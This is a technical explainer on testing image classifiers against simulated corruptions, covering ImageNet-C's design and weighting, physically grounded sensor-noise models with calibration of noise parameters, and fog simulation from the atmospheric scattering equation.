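# Testing image classifiers under simulated fog, rain, snow and sensor noise

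## What a corruption test measures

A corruption test measures how accurately an image classifier labels pictures degraded by fog, rain, snow, sensor noise or some other fault. The tester takes clean photographs with known labels, runs each one through a program that imitates the fault, and counts how many the classifier still gets right. This removes the need to take photographs in bad weather. It also pairs each degraded picture with a clean version of the same scene, so any extra mistakes come from the fault and not from a different choice of scene. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) identifies this pairing as one of the differences between corruption tests and other tests on unfamiliar images.

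The score depends heavily on which corruptions the tester simulates and how much weight mild and severe cases get. Testers often publish scores without stating these weights.

### Classifiers, distribution shift and corruption

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. Today f is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large collection of examples. The standard collection is ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. Researchers test classifiers on 50,000 validation images kept out of training, and the share a classifier gets wrong is its clean error.

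Clean error predicts performance on new photographs only to the extent that they resemble the old ones. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is later given. Wang and colleagues sort these shifts by whether the change is in the images (covariate shift), the mix of labels (label shift), or the relation between image and label (concept shift). For a traffic camera in a mountain town in December, snow across the picture is a covariate shift, while an increase in snowploughs and a decrease in convertibles is a label shift. A decision by the operator to start counting vans as trucks is a concept shift.

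A corruption is a covariate shift that lowers the quality of an image without changing its correct label. A photo of a dog in fog, for example, should still be labelled "dog". *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same.

Corruption tests assume that a distorted picture can still be matched to its original label, which is an idealisation because thick enough fog hides the object. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest of the five levels in the standard benchmark because the damage often obscures the target object. Li and colleagues tried to find out how much information about the label remained in their own set of distorted pictures by training a large classifier directly on them. Its accuracy on one distortion, which breaks the picture into bent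 vertical lines, rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent, so most of those pictures still contained enough information to classify. On another, which pastes image patches over the object, it rose from 24.6 to only 67.4 per cent. Some of the remaining failures may be pictures with nothing left to recognise. Without a check like this or a comparison with human viewers, a tester can't tell whether a classifier failed because it is weak or because the object is unrecognisable.

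### Parameters, seeds and weights

A corruption function, c(x; θ, seed), is a program that damages a clean image x. The parameters θ set the strength and character of the damage, and the seed fixes the random draws so that the same inputs always give the same output.

Gaussian noise is the simplest case. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the standard benchmark's code. This code scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, adds to each a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation θ, and clips the results to that range. For images of ordinary ImageNet size, the five severity levels are θ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. Severity 3 therefore means θ = 0.18 for these images, but θ = 0.08 for images 32 pixels wide or less. Snow has seven parameters, all set by the severity level, while the random seed determines details such as the slant of the streaks.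 *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) warns that equal severity does not mean equal difficulty across corruption types.

One value of θ gives accuracy at one strength of one corruption. To get from there to a single score, someone has to average. The usual definition comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They call a classifier's corruption robustness

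E over c∼C of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

where C is the set of corruptions, y is the correct label, and P is the probability of a right answer on an image drawn from the ordinary, clean distribution. In words: measure accuracy under each corruption, then take the mean. Writing the parameters out shows what the short form conceals:

E over c∼C, θ∼p(θ|c) and seed of P( f(c(x; θ, seed)) = y ).

The new term, p(θ|c), is the distribution over parameters. It describes how often fog of a given density or noise of a given strength occurs. Most benchmarks don't specify it. They test five strengths and average the results, which amounts to assuming that those five are equally common and that no others occur.

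The assumed mix of light and heavy fog can decide which classifier scores higher. Suppose classifier A gets 80 per cent of pictures right in light fog and 40 per cent in heavy fog, while B gets 70 and 60 per cent. If light and heavy fog count equally, B leads by 65 per cent to 60. If only one foggy picture in ten shows heavy fog, A leads by 76 per cent to 69.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the real world. Their benchmark, however, gives every corruption and level a fixed weight without measuring any frequencies, and later authors have mostly done the same. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world. Researchers who study random perturbations more generally have the same problem.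 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that, in the existing literature, whoever runs the assessment is expected to specify a distribution and justify it with evidence from the application, which they consider often infeasible.

### Average case and worst case

Much of the research on robustness instead studies adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as the minimum of P( f(x+δ) = y ), the probability of a correct classification, over all alterations δ smaller than some budget b. This measures performance under the most harmful alteration the budget allows, whereas a corruption test averages performance over damage chosen without regard to the classifier.

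Average-case and worst-case robustness can differ enormously. If one in a thousand small random alterations to an image causes a mistake, the image's average-case score is 0.999. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define worst-case robustness by searching for a harmful alteration to each image separately, so this image's worst-case score is 0. They prove that worst-case robustness never exceeds average-case robustness. They also define a measure between the two, the lowest average score that any noise distribution in a permitted set would produce, for testers who know roughly what the noise looks like but not its exact distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes another compromise, which requires correct answers on most perturbations but tolerates failure on a small share.

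A good adversarial score doesn't guarantee a good fog score, because the proof covers only random alterations that fit inside the same budget. Adversarial budgets are small, and simulated fog changes most of the picture by a lot. In practice, a classifier can also gain one kind of robustness without the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a small classifier with Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, changed its answer 41 per cent less often under mild everyday perturbations such as slight noise, blur or snow.

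For weather, average performance is the natural starting point because conditions such as fog aren't chosen to make the classifier fail. But a rare condition with disastrous results barely changes the average.

### From the scene to the file

An image can be degraded at several points between the scene and the saved file. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) groups these points into the environment, the sensor and optics, processing and compression, and data transfer through the system.

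Fog droplets scatter away part of the light from the scene and scatter daylight in, so far objects fade more than near ones. Raindrops and snowflakes pass in front of the scene and smear into streaks while the shutter is open. Water, mud or ice may sit on the lens, and poor focus or a moving camera blurs the image. Becker and colleagues classify faults by dominant cause, so they count spatter on the lens as environmental even though it is on the camera.

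Behind the lens, the sensor turns light into numbers. Photons arrive at random, which creates noise that varies with the amount of light, and the readout electronics add noise that doesn't depend on the light. *RawVLA* (2026), which simulates these faults for robot cameras, applies both kinds of noise before any processing. A converter then rounds the signal to whole steps. Next, the image signal processor turns the raw readings into a viewable colour picture through steps such as white balance and noise removal. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) points out that each step can add its own distortions. JPEG compression then discards fine detail to save space and can leave visible blocks and ripples. Afterwards, a bad cable or a memory fault can damage the file.

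When building a test, it matters whether noise is added before or after the camera's processing. In a real camera, noise enters early, and later processing steps act on it. If the camera brightens a dark exposure, it amplifies the noise along with the scene, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve. Most corruption functions instead add noise to a finished photograph, so the added noise hasn't been through the camera's processing, including any denoising.

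Faults also occur together. On a foggy evening there is less light, so the camera raises its gain or lengthens the exposure, which adds noise or blur. The processor may then smooth away the noise along with some of the detail. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) suggests that the most demanding conditions may be these combinations of environment, sensor and processing. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) accordingly treats lighting, aperture, exposure and weather as joint causes of an image. A corruption benchmark varies only the type of corruption and its severity, which makes the results easy to read but leaves out the interactions.

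### ImageNet-C, the standard design

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five severity levels each, which gives 75 test sets of 50,000 images. Most later corruption tests either use ImageNet-C or copy its layout.

| Family | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for development |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
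| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

Brightness counts as weather here because daylight varies. Any random element in a corruption differs from image to image, so no two pictures share a fog cloud. Anyone can download the finished images or regenerate them, and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers a version with fixed randomness that produces the same pictures every time. The images in the original release are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the "Gaussian noise" set also contains a little compression damage.

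Under the benchmark's rules, developers may train on ImageNet and any other data they choose, but they are discouraged from training on the 15 test corruptions and asked to say so if they do. Four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter, let developers compare versions of a classifier without using the test corruptions. Some later studies, such as Becker and colleagues' trials of object detectors, add these four to the test, and an average over all 19 is not comparable with one over the original 15. The main score, mean corruption error, divides a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard corruptions do not dominate the average.

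ImageNet-C does not include rain. The only bad-weather conditions in its weather family are snow, frost and fog. The closest corruption to rain is spatter, which is outside the main test and which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as rain or mud blocking a lens. The YAMLE code renders spatter as pale turquoise water at levels 1 to 3 and brown mud at levels 4 and 5. It does not simulate falling streaks, haze that thickens with distance or wet roads. Doing well on spatter therefore shows that a classifier can handle blobs on a lens, but not how well it would perform in a downpour.

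### What the test is for

To estimate how often a ship-recognition camera will fail next winter, a harbour authority needs to test it on only the corruptions that occur in that harbour, at the strengths found there, and weight the results by how often each occurs. Some specialised benchmarks come closer to this. *REOBench* (2025), built for satellite and aerial images, uses only physically plausible corruptions such as haze, cloud and sensor noise, and includes the prevalence of each in its definition of robustness. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a framework that generates a separate list of corruptions and parameters for each field of use.

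A stress test aims instead to find out what breaks the classifier, and at what strength. It can ignore how often each corruption occurs in practice, and it can use extreme settings. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* simulates dead pixels with a probability that rises from 1 to 22 per cent, although most owners would replace a camera that had lost a fifth of its pixels. Becker and colleagues regard ImageNet-C's corruptions as stress tests, built to disrupt the cues that identify an object. The full table of results is more useful than an average, which can hide the one fault that makes the classifier fail.

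A tester may instead want to know how a classifier handles input unlike anything in its training. This was the declared goal of ImageNet-C, and the reason for its rule against training on the test corruptions. For this purpose, corruptions need to be unfamiliar but not necessarily realistic, and their unfamiliarity depends on the training data as much as on the test. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C's corruptions have become much more familiar because classifiers now learn from hundreds of millions of web images, where blur, noise and compression are common. They searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures resembling the benchmark's corruptions. Their replacement benchmark uses deliberately artificial distortions, such as mosaics made of other photographs. They also cite its greater difficulty as evidence that it is less familiar, but this evidence is weaker,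 since a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys more of the picture. Still, the search results are enough to show that a web-trained classifier's high ImageNet-C score may reflect prior exposure to similar corruptions.

These aims call for different tests. Once a classifier has trained on simulated fog, testing it on that fog no longer measures how it handles unfamiliar input. Such training may still be a sensible way to prepare the harbour camera, provided the final check uses fog from another source. Very severe corruption is useful in a stress test but distorts a forecast of performance in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich offered ImageNet-C both as a test on novel corruptions and as a guide to which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. The second use requires evidence about the place where the classifier will work, which weighting 75 test sets equally does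 not provide.

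## Modelling sensor noise

Noise is the easiest corruption in ImageNet-C to express as a formula. The noise in a pixel depends mainly on how much light reached it and the camera's settings, whereas fog depends on the distance to everything in the scene. For a given setting, two numbers describe most of the noise, and a tester who has the camera can measure both.

### Photons and electronics

Shot noise is the random variation in the number of photons that land on a pixel. The number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the count for a pixel that receives an average of 100 photons is typically off by 10, or 10 per cent, while the count for one that receives an average of 10,000 is off by 100, or 1 per cent. The readout electronics add read noise, which doesn't depend on the light and follows a normal distribution fairly closely.

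Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, combine the two in a model of the raw value x, the number a sensor reports before any processing:

x = g(αu + n₁) + n₂.

Here u is the photon count, α the signal per photon, and g the analogue gain, which a photographer sets as ISO. The electronic noise n₁ enters before the amplifier and n₂ after it. Independent errors add their variances, and multiplying a quantity by g multiplies its variance by g². If the pixel expects ū photons, the variance of x is therefore g²α²ū + g²σ₁² + σ₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of n₁ and n₂. The mean of x is μ = gαū, so

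variance = aμ + b, with a = gα and b = g²σ₁² + σ₂².

This is the Poisson-Gaussian model, in which variance increases linearly with brightness from a minimum of b. A higher ISO increases both the slope and b, although the part of b that arises after the amplifier does not change. If the light halves and the camera doubles its gain to compensate, the mean stays the same, but the shot variance doubles and the variance from n₁ quadruples, which is why pictures taken at dusk look grainy.

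Many simulators draw a single normal error with variance aμ + b. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator, notes that this works when many photons arrive. Yoshimura and colleagues tested the approximation on bursts of 100 shots and found that most pixels passed a standard test for normality. Some dark pixels failed because their readings took only a few distinct values. For very dark scenes, it is safer to draw a Poisson count and then add normally distributed read noise, as in the *FBI-Denoiser* (2021) noise model.

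*Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) explains that a sensor adds a constant, the black level, to every reading so that negative noise isn't cut off at zero. The sensor clips readings that still fall outside its range, so the variance near either end of the brightness scale falls below the straight line. *Feature-Align Network with Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Denoising* (2021) reproduces this by adding the noise before clipping.

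### ImageNet-C's noise functions

The benchmark's four noise functions, counting the extra speckle noise, work on values scaled to between 0 and 1, treat each colour of each pixel independently, and clip the result:

- Gaussian noise returns x + N(0, σ²).
- Shot noise returns Poisson(cx)/c.
- Impulse noise replaces x, with probability p, by 0 or 1 at equal odds.
- Speckle noise returns x + x·N(0, σ²).

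The table gives the parameters in YAMLE's adapted copy for images of ordinary ImageNet size. *ConwayNet* (2026) uses the same values for the first three corruptions and extends them to nine levels. Each figure in brackets is the typical (root-mean-square) error that the setting causes in a mid-grey value of 0.5, before clipping.

| Level | Gaussian, σ | Shot, c | Impulse, p | Speckle, σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
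| 1 | 0.08 (0.08) | 60 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.08) |
| 2 | 0.12 (0.12) | 25 (0.14) | 0.06 (0.12) | 0.20 (0.10) |
| 3 | 0.18 (0.18) | 12 (0.20) | 0.09 (0.15) | 0.35 (0.18) |
| 4 | 0.26 (0.26) | 5 (0.32) | 0.17 (0.21) | 0.45 (0.23) |
| 5 | 0.38 (0.38) | 3 (0.41) | 0.27 (0.26) | 0.60 (0.30) |

The shot-noise figures follow from the Poisson rule that a count with mean cx has variance cx. Dividing the count by c divides its variance by c², which leaves x/c. At x = 0.5, the standard deviation is √(0.5/60) ≈ 0.09 at level 1 and √(0.5/3) ≈ 0.41 at level 5. In the camera model, the shot-noise function sets a = 1/c and b = 0, while the Gaussian function sets a = 0 and b = σ². Each function therefore tests only one of the model's two noise terms, although a real sensor always has both.

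The parameter c is also the number of photons that a pure white value represents, which is three at level 5. A mid-grey value then corresponds to an average of one and a half photons, and the noisy result can take only four brightnesses: black 22 per cent of the time, one-third 33 per cent, two-thirds 25 per cent and white 19 per cent. Clipping reduces the standard deviation from 0.41 to about 0.34.

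Clipping affects Gaussian noise too. These functions have no black-level offset to preserve negative errors in dark areas. At level 5, the strongest setting, clipping raises the average value of a black area from 0 to 0.15 and lowers that of a white area from 1 to 0.85, so the setting reduces contrast as well as adding noise.

Impulse noise simulates completely wrong pixel values. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it as a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise and give bit errors as a possible cause. Hot pixels, which accumulate a false signal during the exposure, can produce a similar effect, but they stay in the same place from one picture to the next. Dead circuitry can also black out an entire row. The function places its errors at random, so it reproduces neither of these patterns. It also treats the three colours separately, so the share of damaged pixels is higher than p. At level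 5, p is 0.27, but 61 per cent of pixels have at least one wrong colour.

Speckle noise multiplies the image by a random factor, so its standard deviation is proportional to brightness, whereas that of shot noise grows only with the square root of brightness. Speckle is typical of radar and ultrasound images and is a poor model of the noise in an ordinary camera.

Classifiers lose more accuracy to some of these noise types than to others. *HOLE* (2025) tested a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 89.5 per cent to 63 per cent under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, and to 10 per cent, no better than guessing, when one pixel in ten turned black or white. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, still scored 62 per cent on the second test. However, part of the gap between the two noise types arises because the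 second was stronger. Replacing a tenth of the values causes a root-mean-square error of at least 0.16, against 0.1 for the Gaussian noise.

Testers who want scores comparable with published ones should use the released image files. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend these files over noise computed in memory, so that everyone tests on the same images. Recomputing the noise draws new random values and omits the light JPEG compression applied to the released files.

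### What a camera does to noise

All four functions leave out the camera's processing, which reshapes the noise.

Demosaicing spreads noise to neighbouring pixels. Each sensor pixel measures only red, green or blue, depending on its filter, and the processor estimates the other two colours from the pixels around it, so one bad reading becomes a small coloured blotch. White balance then multiplies each colour, along with its noise, by a different amount. Denoising removes some of the noise, but *ILLRAW* (2026) warns that it can also remove fine structure, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones.

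Gamma correction, which brightens dark tones for display, changes how the noise depends on brightness. Its simplest form is y = x^(1/2.2). The slope of this curve is about 5.6 at a raw value of 0.01 and 0.66 at 0.5, so the same small error is more than eight times larger in deep shadow than in a bright area after correction. Read noise, which is uniform in the raw signal, therefore shows mostly in the shadows. Shot noise becomes almost uniform across brightness levels, because its standard deviation grows as x^0.5 while the slope shrinks as x^−0.55.

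ImageNet-C's shot noise function applies the square-root law to values that have already been gamma-corrected, so the noise is strongest in the bright parts of the picture. In how noise varies with brightness, the plain Gaussian function is closer to a camera's shot noise than the shot noise function is. The calculation assumes that the camera applies only a gamma curve, and denoising or a more complex tone curve would change the result.

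After all these steps the noise is no longer Gaussian, and it is correlated between neighbouring pixels and between colours, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework*. A classifier's early layers combine neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels independent errors but has much less effect on errors that neighbouring pixels share. Shrinking a photograph by averaging also reduces independent noise. A fourfold reduction in each direction turns 16 pixels into one and cuts this noise to a quarter, but ImageNet-C adds its noise after any such reduction, at the size the classifier receives.

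Blotches remain after averaging, which should make camera noise harder to cope with, but denoising and shrinking make it milder. Because these effects oppose each other, it would be difficult to guess from the formulas alone which kind of noise a given classifier handles better.

*Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) calls a test image physically faithful if the camera's processing could have produced it from some raw reading. A photograph with noise added afterwards may fail this strict criterion for every possible camera.

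### Adding noise in raw space

The remedy is to add the noise to the raw signal and process the picture afterwards. This is straightforward if the test photographs exist as raw files. For ordinary finished images, the tester first has to run the processing backwards, a technique usually called unprocessing:

1. Invert the gamma or tone curve, so that values are again proportional to light.
2. Undo the colour correction and divide out the white-balance gains.
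3. Keep one colour per pixel, in the sensor's filter pattern.
4. Scale the values to the light level wanted, then add noise with variance aμ + b.
5. Process the result forwards again, including the denoising and compression that the real camera applies.

Zhang and colleagues use this approach to make training images for software that brightens dark photographs. It can't recover the true raw file, because clipped highlights and detail lost to compression can't be restored, and web photographs seldom come with a record of how the camera processed them. *ISP4ML* (2019), which simulated a raw version of ImageNet, lists the unknown colour and noise profiles of the original pictures as a limitation. The result therefore models a plausible camera, which may not be the one that took the photograph.

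The clean picture also contains some noise already. Take a pixel with 400 photons and a standard deviation of 20. Multiplying its value by a quarter gives 100 with a standard deviation of 5, but a pixel that really received 100 photons would have a standard deviation of 10. The simulation has to supply the difference, a further error of √(100 − 25) ≈ 8.7. Yoshimura and colleagues work this out in general. If the light falls to a fraction p and the gain stays the same, the variance to add is

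p(1 − p)aμ + (1 − p²)b.

In their measurements, ignoring the noise already in a picture did little harm after heavy darkening but gave the wrong amount of noise after mild darkening.

Some newer benchmarks have moved towards this kind of noise. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists ISO noise and low-light noise among the corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC, a successor to ImageNet-C. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces 17 degradations applied to raw images, for testing systems that locate objects or outline regions. Its sensor noise combines shot noise, read noise and the rounding error of a 12-bit converter. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate indoors, also includes row noise, an error shared by a whole row of pixels.

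### Measuring a and b

The model treats noise variance as a linear function of mean pixel value, so a tester can fit it with little more than a series of photographs. The tester fixes the ISO and takes many raw shots of an evenly lit blank surface, then repeats this at several light levels. At each level, the tester calculates every pixel's mean and variance across the shots. A plot of variance against mean gives points near a line with slope a and intercept b.

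Suppose raw values are scaled from 0 to 1 with the black level subtracted, and the variance is 0.0005 at a mean of 0.2 and 0.0013 at a mean of 0.6. The slope a is 0.0008/0.4 = 0.002, and the intercept is 0.0005 − 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0001. A full-scale reading then represents about 1/a = 500 photons. In a shadow with a mean of 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.012, so the signal is less than twice the noise. At a mean of 0.6, the signal is nearly 17 times the noise.

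The intercept is harder to estimate than the slope because it lies at the dark end of the plot. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) therefore takes only the slope from evenly lit shots and measures the intercept b directly from black frames at each ISO. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) adds long exposures in darkness to capture dark current, the signal that builds up in a pixel without any light.

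Yoshimura and colleagues needed no laboratory equipment. They photographed a colour chart in bursts of 100 shots, at two light levels for each of three gains. They fitted the lines with a method that tolerates outliers, and R² was above 0.98 at every gain. They computed the variance over time rather than across a patch of the chart, because the lens makes a uniform patch look slightly uneven, which would count as noise.

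Researchers disagree about how finely to calibrate. Yoshimura and colleagues found no significant difference between colours on their sensor and fitted one line for all. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) fits each colour filter separately, including the two greens, and interpolates between the ISO settings it measured. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow* calibrates every pixel. For a recognition test, a sensible start is to plot the colours together and fit them separately only if the points clearly lie on different lines.

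### Evidence from recognition tests

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) checked whether noise simulated in raw space has the same effect as real darkness on a detector that finds people in raw photographs. They paired well-lit people with people of similar size photographed in low light, darkened the well-lit pictures to match, and repeated this three times with 500 pairs. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1, was 0.30 on real low-light pictures, 0.31 on darkened pictures with the correct noise, and 0.33 on pictures darkened without any noise correction.

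Those gaps are small compared with the run-to-run variations of 0.01 to 0.02. Getting the gain wrong did more damage, with the score falling to 0.26 when the simulation dimmed the picture but left the gain unchanged. Also matching the black level and read noise to the target photograph made almost no difference, so per-pixel calibration would probably have been wasted effort for this detector.

The simulation also covered darker conditions than the real photographs did. Scores on the real photographs stayed roughly level across the collection's range of brightness. On simulated photographs with the gain adjusted, the score fell from about 0.30 at 235 electrons per pixel to 0.19 at 2.

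This experiment didn't include noise added to processed images. Yoshimura and colleagues compared altering images before and after processing, but they did so to train a detector, and they never tried both with the same high-quality processor.

For classifiers, the closest comparison is by Oala and colleagues. They trained networks to recognise white blood cells in microscope images, using twelve versions of the camera's processing, and tested each network on all twelve. Average accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.80 when the processing changed, and to 0.55 under ImageNet-C-style corruptions at level 3. The three best versions to train on were also completely different under the two tests. In a second task, outlining cars in drone pictures, the two top threes had one version in common.

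Oala and colleagues take this as a warning against choosing models by physically unrealistic tests. The disagreement matters to anyone using ImageNet-C to choose a classifier for a particular camera. But it can't be attributed to where the noise enters, because they varied the demosaicing, sharpening and denoising but not the raw noise. The corruptions were also much stronger than the processing changes, and that difference alone could change how the networks rank.

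A cleaner experiment would hold the strength of the noise fixed. The tester would add noise to a raw image, process it, and measure the root-mean-square error of the finished image against a clean version processed the same way. The tester would then add independent noise with the same root-mean-square error to that clean version. If the classifiers ranked differently on the two sets of images, the cause would be the structure of the noise, since its overall size would be equal.

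## Modelling fog

Fog is harder to simulate than sensor noise because its effect depends on distance, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. Some simulators estimate the distances and use them to calculate how fog would scatter the light. ImageNet-C's fog function ignores distance and lays a random cloud pattern over the whole picture.

### The scattering equation

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard optical model for daytime fog:

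I = R·t + L(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·ℓ).

A pixel has the value I in the foggy picture and R in the clear scene, and ℓ is the distance in metres from the camera to the object the pixel shows. L is the atmospheric light, or airlight, which is the colour and brightness of fog too deep to see through. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the attenuation coefficient β sets how fast that share falls with distance.

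Both terms follow from dividing the line of sight into thin slices of thickness ds. Each slice scatters away a fraction β·ds of the light passing through it, so a fraction exp(−βℓ) of the object's light survives the whole distance ℓ. A slice at distance s from the camera also scatters an amount L·β·ds of daylight towards it, which the fog in between reduces by a factor of exp(−βs). Adding up these contributions from s = 0 to s = ℓ gives L(1 − exp(−βℓ)). Distant objects therefore fade towards the colour of the fog rather than black.

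Now take two points at the same distance, with clear values R₁ and R₂. The airlight term is the same for both and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves a difference of t(R₁ − R₂). Fog thus cuts contrast to a fraction t of its clear value. Visibility V is the distance at which this fraction reaches 5 per cent:

exp(−βV) = 0.05, so V = ln(20)/β = 2.996/β ≈ 3/β.

Meteorologists speak of fog only when visibility is below 1 km, so β must be at least 0.003 per metre.

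With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 m. An object at 20 m keeps exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent, of its contrast, and one at 100 m keeps exp(−2), or 14 per cent. Sakaridis and colleagues used this value of β and four others to make Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset.

| β per metre | Visibility | Contrast kept at 20 m | Contrast kept at 100 m |
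|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 82% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 67% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 55% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 30% | 0.2% |

The equation adds amounts of light, so a simulator should apply it before gamma correction. Suppose t is 0.5, the fog is white (L = 1) and the object is black. The camera receives half as much light as it would from a white surface, which a simple gamma curve turns into a pixel value of 0.73. Applying the equation to a gamma-corrected photograph gives 0.5 instead, so the contrast between the object and the fog is almost twice what it should be.

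### The ImageNet-C fog function

ImageNet-C computes each foggy pixel as

(x + a·p)·m/(m + a),

where x is the clean value, m is the brightest value anywhere in the image, p is a random cloud pattern with values from 0 to 1, and a sets the amount of cloud. Writing T for m/(m + a) turns this into

x·T + m·p·(1 − T).

This is the scattering equation with the same transmission T at every pixel and a cloud pattern, m·p, in place of the constant airlight. It is equivalent to placing the whole scene at one distance from the camera, so a nearby kerb and a church tower on the horizon lose the same share of their contrast.

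Most photographs contain at least one nearly white pixel, so m is usually close to 1 and T is close to 1/(1 + a). The values below for a and the texture decay come from YAMLE's adapted copy for images of ordinary ImageNet size.

| Level | a | Texture decay | Contrast kept, near and far | Brightness range of the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 33% | 0.67 |
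| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 25% | 0.75 |

Levels 3 and 4 have the same a, so they remove the same amount of contrast and differ only in the texture of the cloud. That texture comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which game designers also use to make artificial landscapes:

1. Start with a square grid whose side is a power of two, such as 256, and give its corners a value.
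2. Set the centre of each square to the average of its four corners plus a random amount.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of its four nearest neighbours, which are two corners and two centres, plus a random amount.
4. Halve the spacing, shrink the random amount, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every point has a value.
5. Subtract the lowest value and divide by the highest, so that the map runs from 0 to 1.

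The early rounds make large banks of cloud and the later ones add detail. The texture decay controls how quickly the random amount shrinks. The program divides a number by the decay after every round, and the random amount is proportional to the square of that number. The decay of 2 at level 1 therefore cuts the random amount to a quarter each round, and the decay of 1.4 at level 5 cuts it to about half. After three rounds it is 1/64 of its starting size at level 1 but about 1/8 at level 5, so clouds at the higher levels look rougher.

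YAMLE's copy makes the map the same size as the image. The function only works when that size is a power of two, so it stops with an error at the usual input size of 224 pixels. Generating a 256-pixel map and cropping it avoids the problem.

The cloud adds a strong pattern to the image. At level 5, a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes 0.125 where p is 0 and 0.875 where p is 1. The cloud therefore varies over a range of 0.75, while the photograph's range from black to white shrinks to 0.25. Uniform daytime fog with bright airlight would never darken a mid-grey surface to 0.125. A classifier that fails on these images may be failing because of the low contrast or the blotches.

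Comparing fog with ImageNet-C's separate contrast corruption gives a rough indication of whether a classifier's errors come from the added cloud or the loss of contrast. The contrast corruption pulls every pixel value towards the image's average and adds no cloud. At level 1, both corruptions keep 40 per cent of the original contrast. If a classifier does much worse on level 1 fog than on level 1 contrast, the cloud is probably the cause, although the two corruptions also change overall brightness differently.

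The amount of contrast lost also depends on m, which can depend on a single pixel. In a dark picture whose brightest value is 0.6, level 5 keeps 17 per cent of the contrast. Adding one white lamp to the picture raises that to 25 per cent. YAMLE's copy also takes image size into account. For images 32 pixels wide or less, it uses a = 1.5 at level 5, the value that larger images get at level 1.

### Where the distances come from

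Cityscapes includes pairs of stereo camera pictures, and a program can work out depth from how far each point shifts between the left and right ones. The resulting depth maps have large holes and severe errors, so Sakaridis and colleagues repaired them. They threw out depths wherever the matched pixels differed in colour. Then they divided each picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat plane to the depths in each. If a patch had too few valid depths, they used the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, they smoothed the transmission map with a filter that follows edges in the colour picture.

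Rendered scenes don't need these repairs because the program that draws a scene has the position of everything in it. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, added fog to 25,000 computer-generated street scenes to make Foggy Synscapes. They point out that datasets of both real and rendered scenes usually record depth, measured perpendicular to the image plane, whereas the equation needs the distance along the line of sight. A point 30 degrees off the camera's axis at a depth of 100 m is 115 m away. At β = 0.02 it should keep 10 per cent of its contrast, but using depth instead of distance gives 14 per cent.

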